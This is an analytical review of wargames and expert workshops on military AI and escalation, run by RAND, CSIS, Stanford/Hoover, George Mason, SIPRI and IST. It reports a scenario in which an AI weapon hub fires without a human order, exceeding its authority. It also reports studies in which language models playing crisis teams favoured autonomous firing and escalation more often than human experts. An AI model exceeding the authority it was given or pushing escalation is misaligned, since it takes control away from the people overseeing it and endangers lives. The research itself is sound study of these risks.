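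The moves do not fit the ranking very well either. The side with more human control launched the cyberattack and was the first to kill anyone. China's AI produced the one-destroyer blockade, which was strange but fairly mild. China took a harder line after the blockade failed.

In another game, an AI-run US National Security Council was more cautious than a human-run one. *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, compares how the two councils handled an open crisis over Taiwan. The human council declined to use force to defend Taiwan's outlying islands of Kinmen and Matsu, but it escorted ships through a Chinese blockade and told China that it regarded an attack on a US satellite as an act of war. China backed down in the game against the human council and invaded Taiwan in the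 game against the AI council. One game on each side proves little, and running a government's crisis council is a different job from steering a drone. Still, the result is evidence against a ranking that treats human control as the calmer option, and against assuming that the calmer side will avoid a war.

RAND noticed a version of this second difficulty in its own game. The allies' approach was less escalatory, but it left them reacting to China, which could choose when to escalate. The allies kept people in charge and withdrew their fleet, which a navy also has to consider if it reads RAND's findings as a case for human control.

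The game's assumption that a Chinese command would hand over much of the battle to AI also needs support. Many of the Chinese military scholars whom Bresnick reviewed worry about delegating decisions to machines, so this is one possibility among several. The game's cautious American side fits the view of Harvard's Belfer Center, which expects senior US policymakers to limit autonomous weapons in a blockade of Taiwan because of the risk of escalation and the opacity of advanced AI.

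### Did machine speed cause the escalation?

RAND states that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the wargame, but the published moves support this claim less than one would expect.

Most of the important steps did not depend on anyone reacting in seconds. The one-destroyer blockade caused trouble because the Americans could not work out its purpose, and it would have been just as puzzling if the software had taken a week to propose it. China's turn to submarine operations was a change of policy, and the allies sank the submarine after deciding they had seen enough. The autonomous missile defences were probably the fastest systems in the early moves, and they caused no incident, though nobody had yet fired at them.

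When China sank the cargo ship or shot down the aircraft, an automated system might have fired before any officer had time to object. The Sasakawa account does not include how quickly the attacks happened or whether a person ordered them. If Chinese commanders had told the system to attack uncrewed craft, the important decision was to give it that rule. If the system went beyond its instructions, the escalation was accidental.

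The speed of an automated system also affects whether people have time to stop it from doing what its rules dictate. Suppose an automated blockade meets 100 ships that ignore its warnings, and its rules tell it to fire on 40 of them. A supervisor with an hour to check each case cancels half of the attacks, so 20 ships come under fire. With only a minute, the supervisor cancels one in ten, and 36 ships come under fire. If the navy tightens the rules so that the system selects only 5 ships in 100, the expected number of attacks at the same cancellation rates falls to 2.5 with an hour to check and 4.5 with a minute. In this invented case, the rules matter more than the speed, but faster action makes either set of rules more dangerous.

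Laird, a co-author of the RAND report, later described both kinds of danger in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). Laird argues that a state facing very fast weapons may strike first because it fears losing its forces before it can respond. The speed of these weapons could also make fighting move faster than political decisions, leaving leaders no time to negotiate.

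Laird argues that autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict even if they did not speed it up. Suppose one side reduces its attacks to make room for talks. A person might recognise this as restraint, but a weapon instructed to exploit every tactical opportunity may attack. Laird also imagines a war in the Baltics around 2030 in which NATO uses drone swarms against Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad to drive back a Russian invasion. Because of entanglement, Moscow might mistake this for an attempt to weaken its nuclear forces. That example starts in open war, and the danger comes from the choice of targets.

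*A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) suggests that automation could give leaders more time by making military communications more resilient, as well as by speeding up analysis. A government that can still reach its forces has less reason to decide everything at once.

The Sasakawa account, drawing on RAND's classification, also separates automated systems that must act at machine speed from those slow enough to work with people. The fast systems include cyber defences and systems that intercept anti-tank rockets. The slower ones include planning software and loitering weapons, which circle an area while searching for a target. The foundation expects slower weapons to become the most common autonomous systems on future battlefields. If so, commanders will often have time to intervene, but they will also need to understand what the machine is doing and have permission to stop it.

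Better rules could help even if a rival does not adopt them, because making one of the two machines in an encounter more predictable removes some of the risk. Breaking Defense (2024) reports on a tabletop exercise that the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution ran on encounters with Chinese uncrewed craft. The participating experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety protocols for drones and uncrewed vessels even if China refused to agree or broke its word.

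The RAND game supports the claim that opponents can misread the actions of automated forces, and that players may attack uncrewed craft without expecting a violent response. This is narrower than RAND's statement about speed. It is unclear whether slower machines would have kept the peace. Organisers could test this by replaying the game with the same rules and a compulsory pause before each attack, then with fast machines and stricter rules.

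### What RAND claims for a single game

RAND describes its report as an initial, exploratory examination. The autonomous forces were imaginary, so their behaviour depended partly on what the organisers and players assumed about them.

RAND mostly recommends further work. It wants researchers to bring AI into deterrence theory and to play more scenarios at the levels of both military campaigns and national strategy. It also wants planners to assess whether new weapons, and new ways of using them, are likely to cause escalation. The way a weapon is used matters because the same drone can be fairly safe on a supervised patrol and dangerous when enforcing a blockade with permission to fire. RAND adds that past cases in which automated systems engaged friendly or civilian targets may offer lessons about technical failures.

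In the RAND interview, Wong explains the value of games with a remark by Thomas Schelling, the Nobel laureate economist who also worked on wargames at RAND. Schelling observed that however intelligent people are, they cannot list the things that have not occurred to them. The one-destroyer blockade is a good example. It would be an odd entry on an analyst's list of likely causes of war, but because of it, planners can now ask whether the other side would understand the purpose of any military action that software recommends.

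## CSIS's games on not knowing a rival's AI

The two sides in RAND's game differed in so many ways that nobody could tell how much of the escalation came from AI. In early 2023, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran a more controlled test, giving all players the same crisis and varying only what they knew about the rival's AI.

In CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias argue that earlier warnings about AI and escalation had not been tested. Many writers had predicted "flash wars" or other new dangers between nuclear powers, but they relied on literature reviews, invented scenarios and games meant to illustrate a problem. Jensen and his colleagues also think these writers overlooked a benefit. If AI helps a government see what its rival is doing, it removes some of the uncertainty that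 makes crises dangerous.

### A danger that needs no malfunction

The trouble in the strait example starts with a software error. CSIS studied the danger that leaders may escalate even without an error, because of what they believe about the other side's AI.

Military AI is easy to misjudge. Satellite images can show how many destroyers a rival has, but not how good the ships' software is. Governments also have good reason to keep the details secret, because a rival that understands a system can work out how to fool it. Johnson found that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate US military AI, which suggests that such misjudgements already happen.

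CSIS starts from the theory that deterrence is a form of bargaining, in which states use threats and commitments to get what they want without a war. The less each side knows about the other's strength and resolve, the harder it is to encourage restraint. Suppose two states dispute a strait worth 100 units to each of them, and each expects to lose 10 units by fighting, whoever wins. If both know that the first state has a 60% chance of winning, it expects 60 − 10 = 50 from a war, and its rival expects 40 − 10 = 30. Those minimum demands add up to 80, so both would prefer many possible divisions of the strait to a war. But if each side overrates its own AI, the first might put its chance of winning at 70% and the second might put its own at 60%. Their minimum demands would then rise to 60 and 50, which add up to 110, so no division of the strait could satisfy both.

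Uncertainty about a rival's AI can also make peace easier. If both states fear that the other has better AI and put their own chances of winning at 40%, each will accept 30% of what is in dispute. Theory alone therefore cannot show whether this uncertainty makes leaders bolder or more careful.

The remedies also differ from those for a malfunction. Better testing would make the patrol boats in the strait safer, but it would correct a rival's beliefs about the boats only if the rival learned the results and trusted them.

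### How the game worked

CSIS ran two tabletop exercises with 29 players in total, each with at least ten years of national security experience. They all played Green State, a nuclear power with a treaty ally called Orange State. Orange had a maritime territorial dispute with Purple State, Green's nuclear-armed rival. CSIS invented the countries so players would rely less on their existing opinions of China or the United States.

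The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups in separate rooms. Both groups received the same account of the crisis, the same military balance and the same instructions, which were to deter Purple from attacking Green's allies and to limit the risk of a wider war. Only the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI differed. The informed group knew the extent of Purple's AI, which was about equal to Green's. The uninformed group knew that Purple had military AI but not how Purple used it in making decisions.

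Purple's moves followed a script, though the players did not know this. Wargamers call this design "1.5-sided". It is closer to a tabletop exercise than to a full wargame, because nothing the players did could change Purple's next move. The script made the groups easier to compare, since both faced the same provocations. But it also kept CSIS from learning whether a player's choice would have ended the crisis or made it worse.

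The game began during a crisis but before any fighting. Informed players disagreed about whether Purple's first actions were hostile, so it started somewhere between tension and open crisis. CSIS therefore could not test whether ignorance of a rival's AI makes crises more frequent.

In the first round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24, with six options for each of four *instruments of power*: diplomacy, information, military force and economic pressure. CSIS ranked each set of six from 1 (least escalatory) to 6 (most escalatory).

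Purple then fired 40 cruise missiles at an Orange airfield and naval base. Orange intercepted half of them, but the others reportedly killed as many as 20 Orange personnel, along with four Green military advisers. In the third round, Purple attacked Green itself, hitting early-warning radars, intelligence satellites and bomber bases. It threatened to use nuclear weapons if Green struck again.

In both of these rounds, players chose a military response and the part of Purple's *battle network* it should affect. A battle network links sensors, communications, data processing and decision-makers to weapons. Players also rated the risk that their response would lead to nuclear escalation, again from 1 to 6, where 2 meant a limited conventional clash, 4 a limited nuclear attack and 6 a large nuclear attack on civilians.

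### What the players chose

CSIS found only one statistically significant difference between the groups (one larger than chance alone would usually produce), and it came in the last round.

| What CSIS compared | Informed players | Uninformed players | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments of power, round 1 | Nobody relied on a single instrument | Nobody relied on a single instrument | No |
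| Escalation level of responses, round 1 | 10 choices at level 1; 14 (36%) at level 3 | 4 choices at level 1; 23 (60%) at level 3 | No |
| Part of the battle network to target | Leaned towards processing and decision-making | Leaned towards weapons | No |
| Perceived risk, round 2 | Limited conventional retaliation | Limited conventional retaliation | No |
| Perceived risk, round 3 | Higher risk of conventional strikes on nuclear forces | Higher risk of conventional strikes on nuclear forces | No |
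| Military response, round 3 | Limited strikes | Heavier strikes, still without nuclear weapons | Yes |

Informed and uninformed players escalated to a similar level on average in the first round, but CSIS noticed that informed players chose more of the mildest signals because they expected Purple's AI to detect them. Uninformed players preferred mid-level moves that would test Purple's abilities and resolve.

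This difference is suggestive at best. The percentages imply about 39 choices in the informed group and 38 in the other. If the choices were independent, a gap as wide as 36% against 60% would arise by chance roughly 3% to 5% of the time. But the choices were not independent, because each player made several, and the gap concerns only one of six levels. The comparison also probably leaves some choices out, since 29 players would have made 87 choices, not 77.

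The players' discussions explain their choice of targets better than the scores do. Informed players wanted to confuse the software that advised Purple's leaders in order to slow the crisis and prevent retaliation at machine speed. They were more wary of hitting data centres, which often share sites with power and telecommunications equipment, because civilians might die. Uninformed players did not know what an attack on Purple's software would achieve, so they preferred to destroy weapons that Purple could use to retaliate. Some warned that cutting Purple's communications would leave its AI with outdated information, which would make the AI's advice worse.

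Green therefore had a reason to weaken Purple's AI but also a reason not to blind it. CSIS worries that blinding a nuclear rival could set off an automated response like that of the Soviet "dead hand" nuclear launch system.

By the third round, both groups believed they were at war. The uninformed players argued for "escalating to de-escalate", hitting Purple hard enough to stop the fighting and make up for what they did not know about its AI. The informed players chose limited strikes that left Purple a way out, although they expressed more concern about a limited nuclear strike. If the result is sound, ignorance of a rival's AI affected how hard the players fought more than how they behaved before the fighting. The writer of a peacetime scenario would then have better reason to introduce that ignorance late in the story than to make it the cause of the first clash.

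### How much the comparison can show

CSIS treats the similar choices in the first round as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. But both groups faced a rival with military AI, so comparing them cannot show how they would have treated a rival without it. CSIS itself proposes adding a "no AI" group to future studies.

It also proposes a group whose rival has more AI. This matters because the informed players knew the two sides were about equal, which may be why they showed restraint. An intelligence report that Purple was far ahead might have alarmed them more than no report at all.

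The groups were also so small that finding no difference between them is weak evidence that ignorance has no effect. Suppose ignorance doubles the share of players who choose an aggressive response, from 30% to 60%. With 15 players in one group and 14 in the other, a standard test would miss this effect more than half the time. Organisers would need about 40 players in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, a War on the Rocks article on making wargames more scientific, describes wargames as typically having few runs and uncontrolled variables, largely because organisers lack resources.

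The one significant result needs caution too, because it was one of at least six comparisons. If ignorance had no effect and each of six comparisons had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The players gave a reason for the result that fits their choices, which makes it more believable. But the players in each room talked to one another, so a few persuasive people could have swayed a whole group.

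The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* offers some outside support for the similar risk ratings. It draws on interviews, a workshop and scenarios, and concludes that escalation thresholds depend on effects on the ground, such as casualties, regardless of whether a weapon uses AI. But the Atlantic Council, like CSIS, relied on expert judgement, and CSIS warns that experts may fail to see change coming.

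### When looking for information looks like a threat

The evidence about how much information players wanted comes mainly from their discussions. Both groups wanted more surveillance of Purple, and both recognized that Purple's software might misclassify this surveillance as preparation to attack. Informed players thought that diplomats could explain the extra flights. They also expected software trained on past events to rate war as unlikely, because wars are rare.

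That reassurance depends on how Purple's designers built the system. If they treated a missed attack as 10,000 times worse than a false alarm, the software should raise the alarm whenever it calculates the chance of an attack to be above about 1 in 10,000. It could therefore warn Purple's leaders of an attack even when the calculated chance is very low.

Uninformed players used diplomacy more. They wanted each side to understand the other's AI, and they discussed asking a third party to mediate and moving ships and aircraft away from Purple. But they also wanted to find out whether Purple's surveillance relied on AI that might misread them. Some feared that trying to find out would undermine their efforts to calm the crisis, but the players eventually decided the information was worth the risk.

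CSIS identifies a possible new route to inadvertent escalation, in which a state tests a rival's AI to reduce its own uncertainty and the rival takes the test as a threat. Although CSIS's game began in a crisis, this kind of escalation could easily start in peacetime. In the strait, one navy might send a fast boat towards the other's uncrewed patrol to see how quickly the software reacts. The crew would consider this research, but officers on the other side would see a boat rushing at their patrol.

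Leaders may also know too little about their own AI. In a workshop, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) took experts through an unfolding crisis over Taiwan and offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that would suggest military actions and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know how it worked so that they could interpret its advice. Getting that answer takes time, but they could at least ask the people who built the system, whereas Green's players could not ask the builders of Purple's AI.

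Knowing which AI a government uses might help its rivals interpret its actions. *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, a CSIS study from the same lab, tested eight language models. All eight recommended more escalatory responses for the United States, Britain and France than for China and Russia. If Beijing knew that US officials had consulted one of these models, it might attribute part of a harsh US response to the software. Otherwise, it might take the whole response as a sign of what US leaders intended.

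CSIS recommends that rival states discuss their military AI before a crisis, which it calls moving "from open skies to open algorithms". It also suggests rules on attacking the decision and processing parts of a nuclear rival's battle network. Such rules would be hard to keep in wartime, since the informed players thought that confusing Purple's decision software could slow the crisis.

Being open about algorithms is also difficult, because the details that would reassure a rival could help it defeat the system. States might do better to disclose how their systems will behave instead. A navy could announce that its uncrewed boats will stay at least 500 metres from crewed vessels, and its rival could check this by watching the boats, without seeing any code.

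## The Stanford game of a US–China crisis with an AI-enabled weapon

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) describes a Stanford University game in which US officials decide how far to trust a new AI-enabled weapon to defend a fleet near Taiwan. The researchers varied how good the players' own AI was, whereas CSIS varied what players knew about a rival's AI. The researchers also gave the crisis to language models and compared the models' choices with those of human experts.

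Jacquelyn Schneider directs the Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, 2024), an archive record of the game, dates the sessions from 8 August 2023 to 19 November 2024 and lists players from government, the armed forces, industry and academia. One version of the paper covers 107 participants in 21 teams and a later one covers 214 in 48 teams, probably because the sessions ran over such a long period.

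### A crisis already under way

The players' briefing, the Hoover Institution's *U.S.‐PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), starts in April 2026, when Chinese bombers enter Taiwan's air defence identification zone in unusually large numbers. In May the United States promises Taiwan advanced missiles, which will require up to 1,000 US advisers on the island. China responds in June with exercises that look like a rehearsal for an invasion, and the United States sends an aircraft carrier and its escorts.

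The Chinese coast guard then orders the fleet to leave. Boats of China's maritime militia, fishing crews who work with the armed forces, manoeuvre dangerously close to the US ships, and Chinese fighter jets lock their missile systems onto the ships. A US destroyer with a mechanical fault tries to return to port, and the militia crowds it. When a US helicopter brings extra security personnel, the militia fires at it with light weapons. Nobody is hurt, and the US commander does not shoot back.

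The players make their first decision at this point, so for them the game starts in open crisis. The briefing describes the events that raised tension earlier, but the organisers scripted them and no player could have stopped them.

The briefing also gives the players reasons to want the weapon. The crews are overworked, and their existing defences cannot keep up with the number of boats and aircraft. The new system links the defences of every ship in the group, distinguishes friend from foe and ranks targets by importance. It has passed its tests but has never been used in a crisis. It can fire by itself or wait for a person to approve each shot, and it is 25–30% more effective in combat when it fires by itself.

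The players act as deputy cabinet officials, joined by the commander of US forces in the region. The president wants their advice and gives them three priorities, in this order: protect American lives, limit damage to the fleet and avoid escalating the crisis.

### Four versions of the weapon

In the first move, each team describes the outcome it wants and picks one or more of seven orders for the fleet. The mildest is to hold fire whatever happens, and the most forceful is to fire at nearby Chinese vessels with any weapon the commander thinks appropriate. Three of the orders specify who chooses targets and who decides whether to fire: the AI does both, the AI chooses targets and a person decides whether to fire, or people do both.

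The researchers varied two features of the weapon and randomly assigned teams to one of the four combinations. Some teams learned that it had assessed threats correctly in 70–85% of tests, others in 95–99%. Some learned that the crew had only basic training, mostly on computers, and others that the crew was well trained and the system had been through trials in very similar conditions.

Random assignment matters because teams differ in ways nobody can fully measure. One might include a cautious admiral and another a persuasive hawk. If teams had chosen their version of the weapon, hawkish teams might have picked the accurate one, and its accuracy would then have seemed to cause their aggression. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, so the treatment probably caused any gap between the groups that is too large to be luck.

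Crossing the two features also requires fewer teams, because all 21 teams in the smaller sample help measure the effects of both accuracy and training, with about half on each side of each comparison. But each combination has only about five teams, too few to show whether good training makes up for an inaccurate weapon. The 107 people do not count as 107 independent results, because the members of each team decided together.

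Like the CSIS games, this one had no comparison group without AI, so it cannot show whether having such a weapon makes war more likely.

### After the weapon kills

The second move begins three days later, after hundreds of incidents. A destroyer in the AI-enabled network has fired on militia boats, causing heavy Chinese casualties. Chinese social media users treat the dead as heroes and demand that their government punish the United States, while US allies wait to see what Washington does.

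Every team gets this news, even if it ordered the fleet to hold fire at all costs, because in the script the president decides to use the weapon. As with Purple's missiles in the CSIS game, the organisers supplied the escalation, so the useful evidence is how the teams responded to it.

The researchers then varied China's behaviour, again at random. In the *status quo* version, China condemns the shooting and announces exercises but also calls for calm, and its militia and coast guard withdraw from around the fleet. In the *revisionist* version, US intelligence reports a secret speech in which Xi Jinping says the time has come to take Taiwan. China also declares the surrounding seas its internal waters and claims control of all flights to and from the island. Teams choose from 14 responses, including diplomacy, economic incentives, cyber operations, a military draft and an attack.

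No one plays China in this game, so, like the CSIS games, it is closer to a tabletop exercise than to a full wargame. Schneider uses "wargame" more broadly. In an interview published by the Hoover Institution, she says a wargame has human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario, none of which requires an opponent.

### What the human teams chose

In the version of the paper with 107 participants, only China's behaviour had a statistically clear effect on the human teams.

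| What the researchers varied | Human teams | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI weapon | No clear effect, but a tendency towards one | Effect | Effect |
| Crew training | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| China's behaviour after the deaths | Effect | Effect | Effect |

With so few teams, a standard test can miss a large difference, so the game does not show that the experts did not care how accurate the weapon was. For example, if 2 of 10 teams with the inaccurate weapon let it fire by itself, and 7 of 11 teams with the accurate one did, the rates would be 20% and 64%. A standard test would put the chance of a result at least that extreme arising by luck at about 8%, while researchers usually want less than 5%. If 8 of the 11 teams had let the accurate weapon fire by itself, the figure would have been below 5%.

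The players may also have thought that neither weapon was good enough. A weapon that assessed 300 encounters over three days would make 45 to 90 mistakes at 70–85% accuracy, and 3 to 15 at 95–99%. Even at 99%, the chance of no mistakes is only about 5% if the errors are independent. The accuracy figure also does not distinguish missed attacks from false alarms, which have very different consequences for a fleet surrounded by fishing boats.

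The result on China's behaviour is less surprising, but it shows that a strong influence is detectable even in a sample this small. It cannot show which part of that behaviour the teams responded to, because the two versions differ in several ways. A team might have reacted to Xi's speech, to the claim on Taiwan's airspace or to the fact that the militia had not gone home.

Every team in the game has to respond to deaths caused by software. It would be useful to tell half the teams instead that a frightened sailor fired the fatal shots, so that the researchers could test whether the AI's role in the deaths changes what leaders do next.

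### The same crisis played by language models

For the comparison, Lamparth and colleagues used two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and a version of GPT-4. A later version of the paper adds GPT-4o. All three are far behind current models, so their preferences are weak evidence of what a model would recommend today. In a 2026 game described by War on the Rocks, AI players in a militarised crisis between two nuclear powers at first avoided war. This surprised the organisers, who had expected escalation based on earlier studies.

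One model wrote the discussion for a whole team and then chose the team's actions. The researchers gave it the same briefing and options as the human players, along with backgrounds drawn from those players. They simulated ten teams of six in all eight combinations of the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and China's behaviour, for a total of 80 games.

With 40 games on each side of a comparison, a difference between 20% and 45% would already be statistically significant. This may be why the effect of accuracy was clear for the models but only a tendency for people.

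In the version with 107 participants, the choices of models and people overlapped much more with each other than with random picks. This is weak evidence of similarity, because random picks would sometimes combine an order to hold fire at all costs with an order to shoot. The researchers also compared models with human teams on each of the 21 possible actions, and found no significant difference on 13 for GPT-3.5 and on 8 for GPT-4. These counts probably overstate the agreement, because 21 human teams are too few to reveal moderate differences.

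In the first move, the models and the human teams differed most clearly over the weapon. GPT-3.5 let the AI choose targets and fire by itself more often than the human teams did. GPT-4 more often let it choose targets while a person controlled the firing. Both models also strongly favored "Hold fire unless fired upon". That order is less restrained than it sounds when combined with automatic firing, because the software then has to determine whether someone has fired, in a crisis where the militia has already shot at a helicopter.

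In the second move, both models chose to increase arms production and to offer economic incentives more often than people did. The researchers concluded that the models were more willing than people to escalate in the first move, but found no clear pattern in the second.

The models also differed from each other, so a government that switched from one to another would have received different advice about the same crisis. GPT-3.5 ordered the fleet to fire at Chinese vessels in 23 more games per hundred than GPT-4, and it called up reserves or started a draft in 52 more. GPT-4 leaned towards a defensive military posture and cyber operations. In the later version of the paper, GPT-4o, the newest of the three models, chose clandestine or special operations in 36 more games per hundred than GPT-3.5 and 22 more than GPT-4.

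### How the instructions changed the models' choices

The researchers removed the president's three priorities from the models' briefing to test whether they mattered. The models were more forceful with the priorities included, even though one priority was to avoid escalation. In the version with 107 participants, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels in 17 more games per hundred when it had the priorities, and let the AI weapon fire by itself more often. GPT-4 did not fire more, but it dropped the orders to hold fire unless fired upon and to hold fire unless the president approved, each in 24 more games per hundred.

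Protecting American lives was first on the president's list of priorities and avoiding escalation was last, so both models may have been following the list, though they disagreed about how much force it justified. All the human players had the list, so it is unclear whether adding it would have made experts more forceful in the same way.

The researchers also had the models write longer discussions, adding about 350 words at a time, to test whether the models had in effect already decided and were only writing a conversation to match. With longer discussions, the models chose fewer passive orders, such as holding fire at all costs. The discussion therefore affected the outcome, although a government might not expect the length of a simulated meeting to change the advice.

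The researchers scored each team's overall aggressiveness by counting its aggressive actions and subtracting its de-escalatory ones. Longer discussions raised the models' scores and brought them closer to the human teams'. But the researchers acknowledge that their labels are subjective, and it is odd that they count foreign intelligence, domestic intelligence, information operations and arms production as aggressive. A team that chose all four along with diplomacy would score 4 − 1 = 3, while a team that only attacked would score 2 at most.

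Of the 14 responses available in the second move, 12 count as aggressive. Longer discussions also led the models to choose more actions in total, which would usually raise the raw count of aggressive actions. Passive orders declined, however, which suggests that the increase in aggression was partly real. The researchers chose the discussion length for their final comparison only after seeing these results, so the overlap with human players partly reflects that choice.

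The simulated discussions poorly imitated a real meeting. Almost every player spoke once, stated a preference and agreed with the others. In one GPT-3.5 example, the players said they would return to the options later and never did. The researchers call this agreement a "farcical harmony", and it persisted when they told the models that the players had to argue before reaching an agreement. GPT-4 wrote better discussions than GPT-3.5, and the weapon's accuracy provoked some disagreement.

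The simulated players' personalities made no significant difference in either move, even when the researchers described every member of a team as a strict pacifist in some runs and as an aggressive sociopath in others. This made the models poor substitutes for human players, since organisers recruit different kinds of people partly to see how much the outcome depends on who is playing. The eighty simulated games showed one model's habits precisely, but not how a cautious admiral and a hawkish diplomat would have disagreed.

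### The scenario at George Mason University

The game in which an AI-run National Security Council was more cautious than a human one used an adapted version of the Stanford scenario. Jaffer and Jones (2024) report in *Artificial Instinct* that the organisers kept the 2026 setting and the stranded US destroyer but added new events and let people play China. The organisers ran the game in December 2023, with GPT-4 playing each official and the full committee.

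The human team threatened force, used offensive cyber operations and imposed wider sanctions. GPT-4 mostly proposed high-level diplomacy and defensive steps, though late in the game it signalled that it might escalate in response to a Chinese build-up. This looks like the opposite of the Stanford finding that models were more ready to escalate at first. But the George Mason game called for recommendations over several turns, while the Stanford teams ticked boxes on two fixed lists, the first of which covered only whether and how to fire.

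GPT-4's long lists were useful because they included plans for evacuation, humanitarian aid and a campaign to win public support. The human team had not considered these, but its members said afterwards that they would probably have done so, and often adopted them, if staff or an AI assistant had raised them. GPT-4 also did not answer some direct questions, and it kept to its original priorities while the human players moved on to longer-term aims.

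Jaffer and Jones caution that Americans played the Chinese side and may have assumed that Beijing thinks as they do. The China team was also not fully separated from the human council's meetings, so it may have understood the humans' intentions better than GPT-4's. That could have affected its decision to back down against one and invade against the other.

### Playing the Chinese side

Schneider's group has since run the scenario from the Chinese side. *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a Vox article (Keating, 2026), describes a session in Washington in autumn 2025 in which congressional-style staffers and China specialists played the vice-chairs of China's Central Military Commission, who advise Xi.

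The group was bipartisan and included Keating himself. This session also started in open crisis, after the militia had fired on the US helicopter.

This time a Chinese naval commander wanted to switch on an AI hub that would coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the area. The hub had reached 95% accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat. Keating's group agreed to use it only if a person gave the final order to fire. A few days later the hub malfunctioned, fired on a US vessel and killed Americans. US ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and Chinese intelligence reported that President Trump was close to declaring an alliance with Taiwan and basing troops there.

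All the groups in the session kept a person in control of firing, however dangerous the crisis became. Keating does not give the number of groups. The participants were Americans imagining Chinese generals, so the result is better evidence of American instincts than of Chinese ones. It does fit the worries about delegating decisions to machines that Bresnick found among Chinese military scholars.

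The script also didn't test the players' safeguard. They had required a human order before any shot, but the hub fired, either because the fault bypassed the control or because somebody approved a bad recommendation. Better engineering might fix a faulty control, while an officer who trusts the machine too much needs more time, better information or different training. Rebecca Hersman, a former Pentagon official, told Keating that meaningful human control requires, at a minimum, that a system never exceed the authority a person has given it. The hub exceeded its authority if it fired without an order.

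Schneider also helped develop the tabletop exercise on Chinese uncrewed craft that led experts to recommend new safety protocols. According to Breaking Defense, existing agreements on encounters at sea either cover only vessels with crews or require precautions an uncrewed vessel cannot take, such as keeping a lookout on duty at all hours. Tom Shugart, a retired US submarine commander, drew up options for the exercise that ranged from a US statement of new norms to extensive negotiations with China. Governments could adopt such rules in peacetime, months before the point when the Stanford players receive their first briefing.

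## Expert workshops on military AI and nuclear escalation

Experts can also discuss a written scenario without playing it. Nobody has to win, so organisers can bring together people who might never agree to face each other in a wargame, including diplomats from rival states. Participants can also spend the day on remedies, which players in a crisis rarely have time for. But the organisers then have to draw a finding from a long conversation.

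### SIPRI's workshop in Stockholm

SIPRI held a workshop on military AI and nuclear escalation on 22–23 September 2025. According to SIPRI, the participants were diplomats and experts on nuclear weapons, military AI and arms control, including some from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. SIPRI researchers led the sessions, which followed three scenarios. The Carnegie Corporation of New York funded the workshop.

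The participants discussed whether military AI creates new escalation risks or makes existing ones worse, a question Chernavskikh and Palayer had raised in their June 2025 SIPRI paper. The answer affects the choice of remedy. If AI mainly makes false alarms more common, governments can start with tools they already have, such as hotlines and independent checks on warnings. If it creates a new danger, such as two command systems reacting to each other within seconds, a hotline may be too slow. Governments would then need to limit what the systems may do without human involvement.

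A workshop with experts from different countries can also reveal whether they disagree about which steps are plausible. Suppose a scenario has China treat a US missile-defence alert as the start of an attack. If American and Chinese experts both find this implausible, the scenario's writer should probably drop the step. If only the Americans do, they may have misjudged what China would treat as an attack, and such misjudgments can lead to inadvertent escalation. The workshop's record should therefore show who rejected each step, at least by country.

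SIPRI has not released that kind of record. Its announcement does not describe the three scenarios, so it is unclear whether they began in peace, tension or open crisis. SIPRI promised a publication drawing on the discussions, but its list of papers on AI and other new technologies had no such entry on 19 November 2026. The list is incomplete, so the publication may exist. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) appeared a month after the workshop but came from a separate project funded by the German foreign ministry. Without the scenarios or the participants' reactions to them, the workshop is evidence of little more than that experts from rival nuclear powers will discuss the subject together.

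### Four future worlds

On 10 April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) brought together more than 60 senior officials, technical experts and people from civil society in Washington to consider how AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) might affect nuclear deterrence over the next five years. Groups discussed four hypothetical worlds, which the organisers used partly so that people could talk openly without revealing classified information. IST's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* contains the four worlds and the discussion questions.

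The designers started from two uncertainties: how much AI states will build into NC3, and whether they will agree on rules for it.

| World | AI in NC3 | International rules | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stability Zone | Extensive, but only people can order a launch | Nearly all nuclear-armed states have signed a joint declaration | Officers may rely too heavily on the software in a crisis |
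| AI Arms Race | Extensive, including software that updates nuclear target lists | None | Software errors, deception and cyberattacks may reinforce one another |
| Human-Controlled Stability | Mostly logistics, maintenance and route planning | Declarations and reporting, which are hard to verify | States may hedge in secret or slide into dependence on AI |
| Asymmetric Instability | Limited in the United States and China, aggressive in Russia, Pakistan and North Korea | Weak, because some states refuse to take part | Cautious states may abandon their restraint to keep up |

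Two uncertainties with two answers each would normally produce four combinations, one of them a world with little AI and no rules. IST replaced that combination with a world in which states make different choices from one another, which is more realistic because rivals may adopt a technology at different speeds.

A peacetime scenario describes conditions, without a triggering event, a deadline or a commander who has to give an order. For example, if two navies patrol the same strait, a crisis scenario would present a false alarm about a minelayer and give an admiral an hour to respond. A peacetime scenario would describe both navies using uncrewed patrol boats with no agreement about them, and participants would discuss how this came about and what would make it safer.

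IST's groups worked backwards. They had to name the eight to ten decisions or events needed by 2030 for their world to emerge. They then looked for risks and safeguards and considered how AI would affect attack detection, target selection and advice to leaders.

This approach suits questions about how crises arise. A group that traces the history of a world can discuss whether a treaty or a deployment years earlier would have made a crisis less likely, but it cannot find out whether an officer in the AI Stability Zone would overrule the software, because nobody plays that officer. None of the four worlds opens with a crisis between nuclear-armed states. The two stable worlds are closest to peace, and the two unstable ones to tension.

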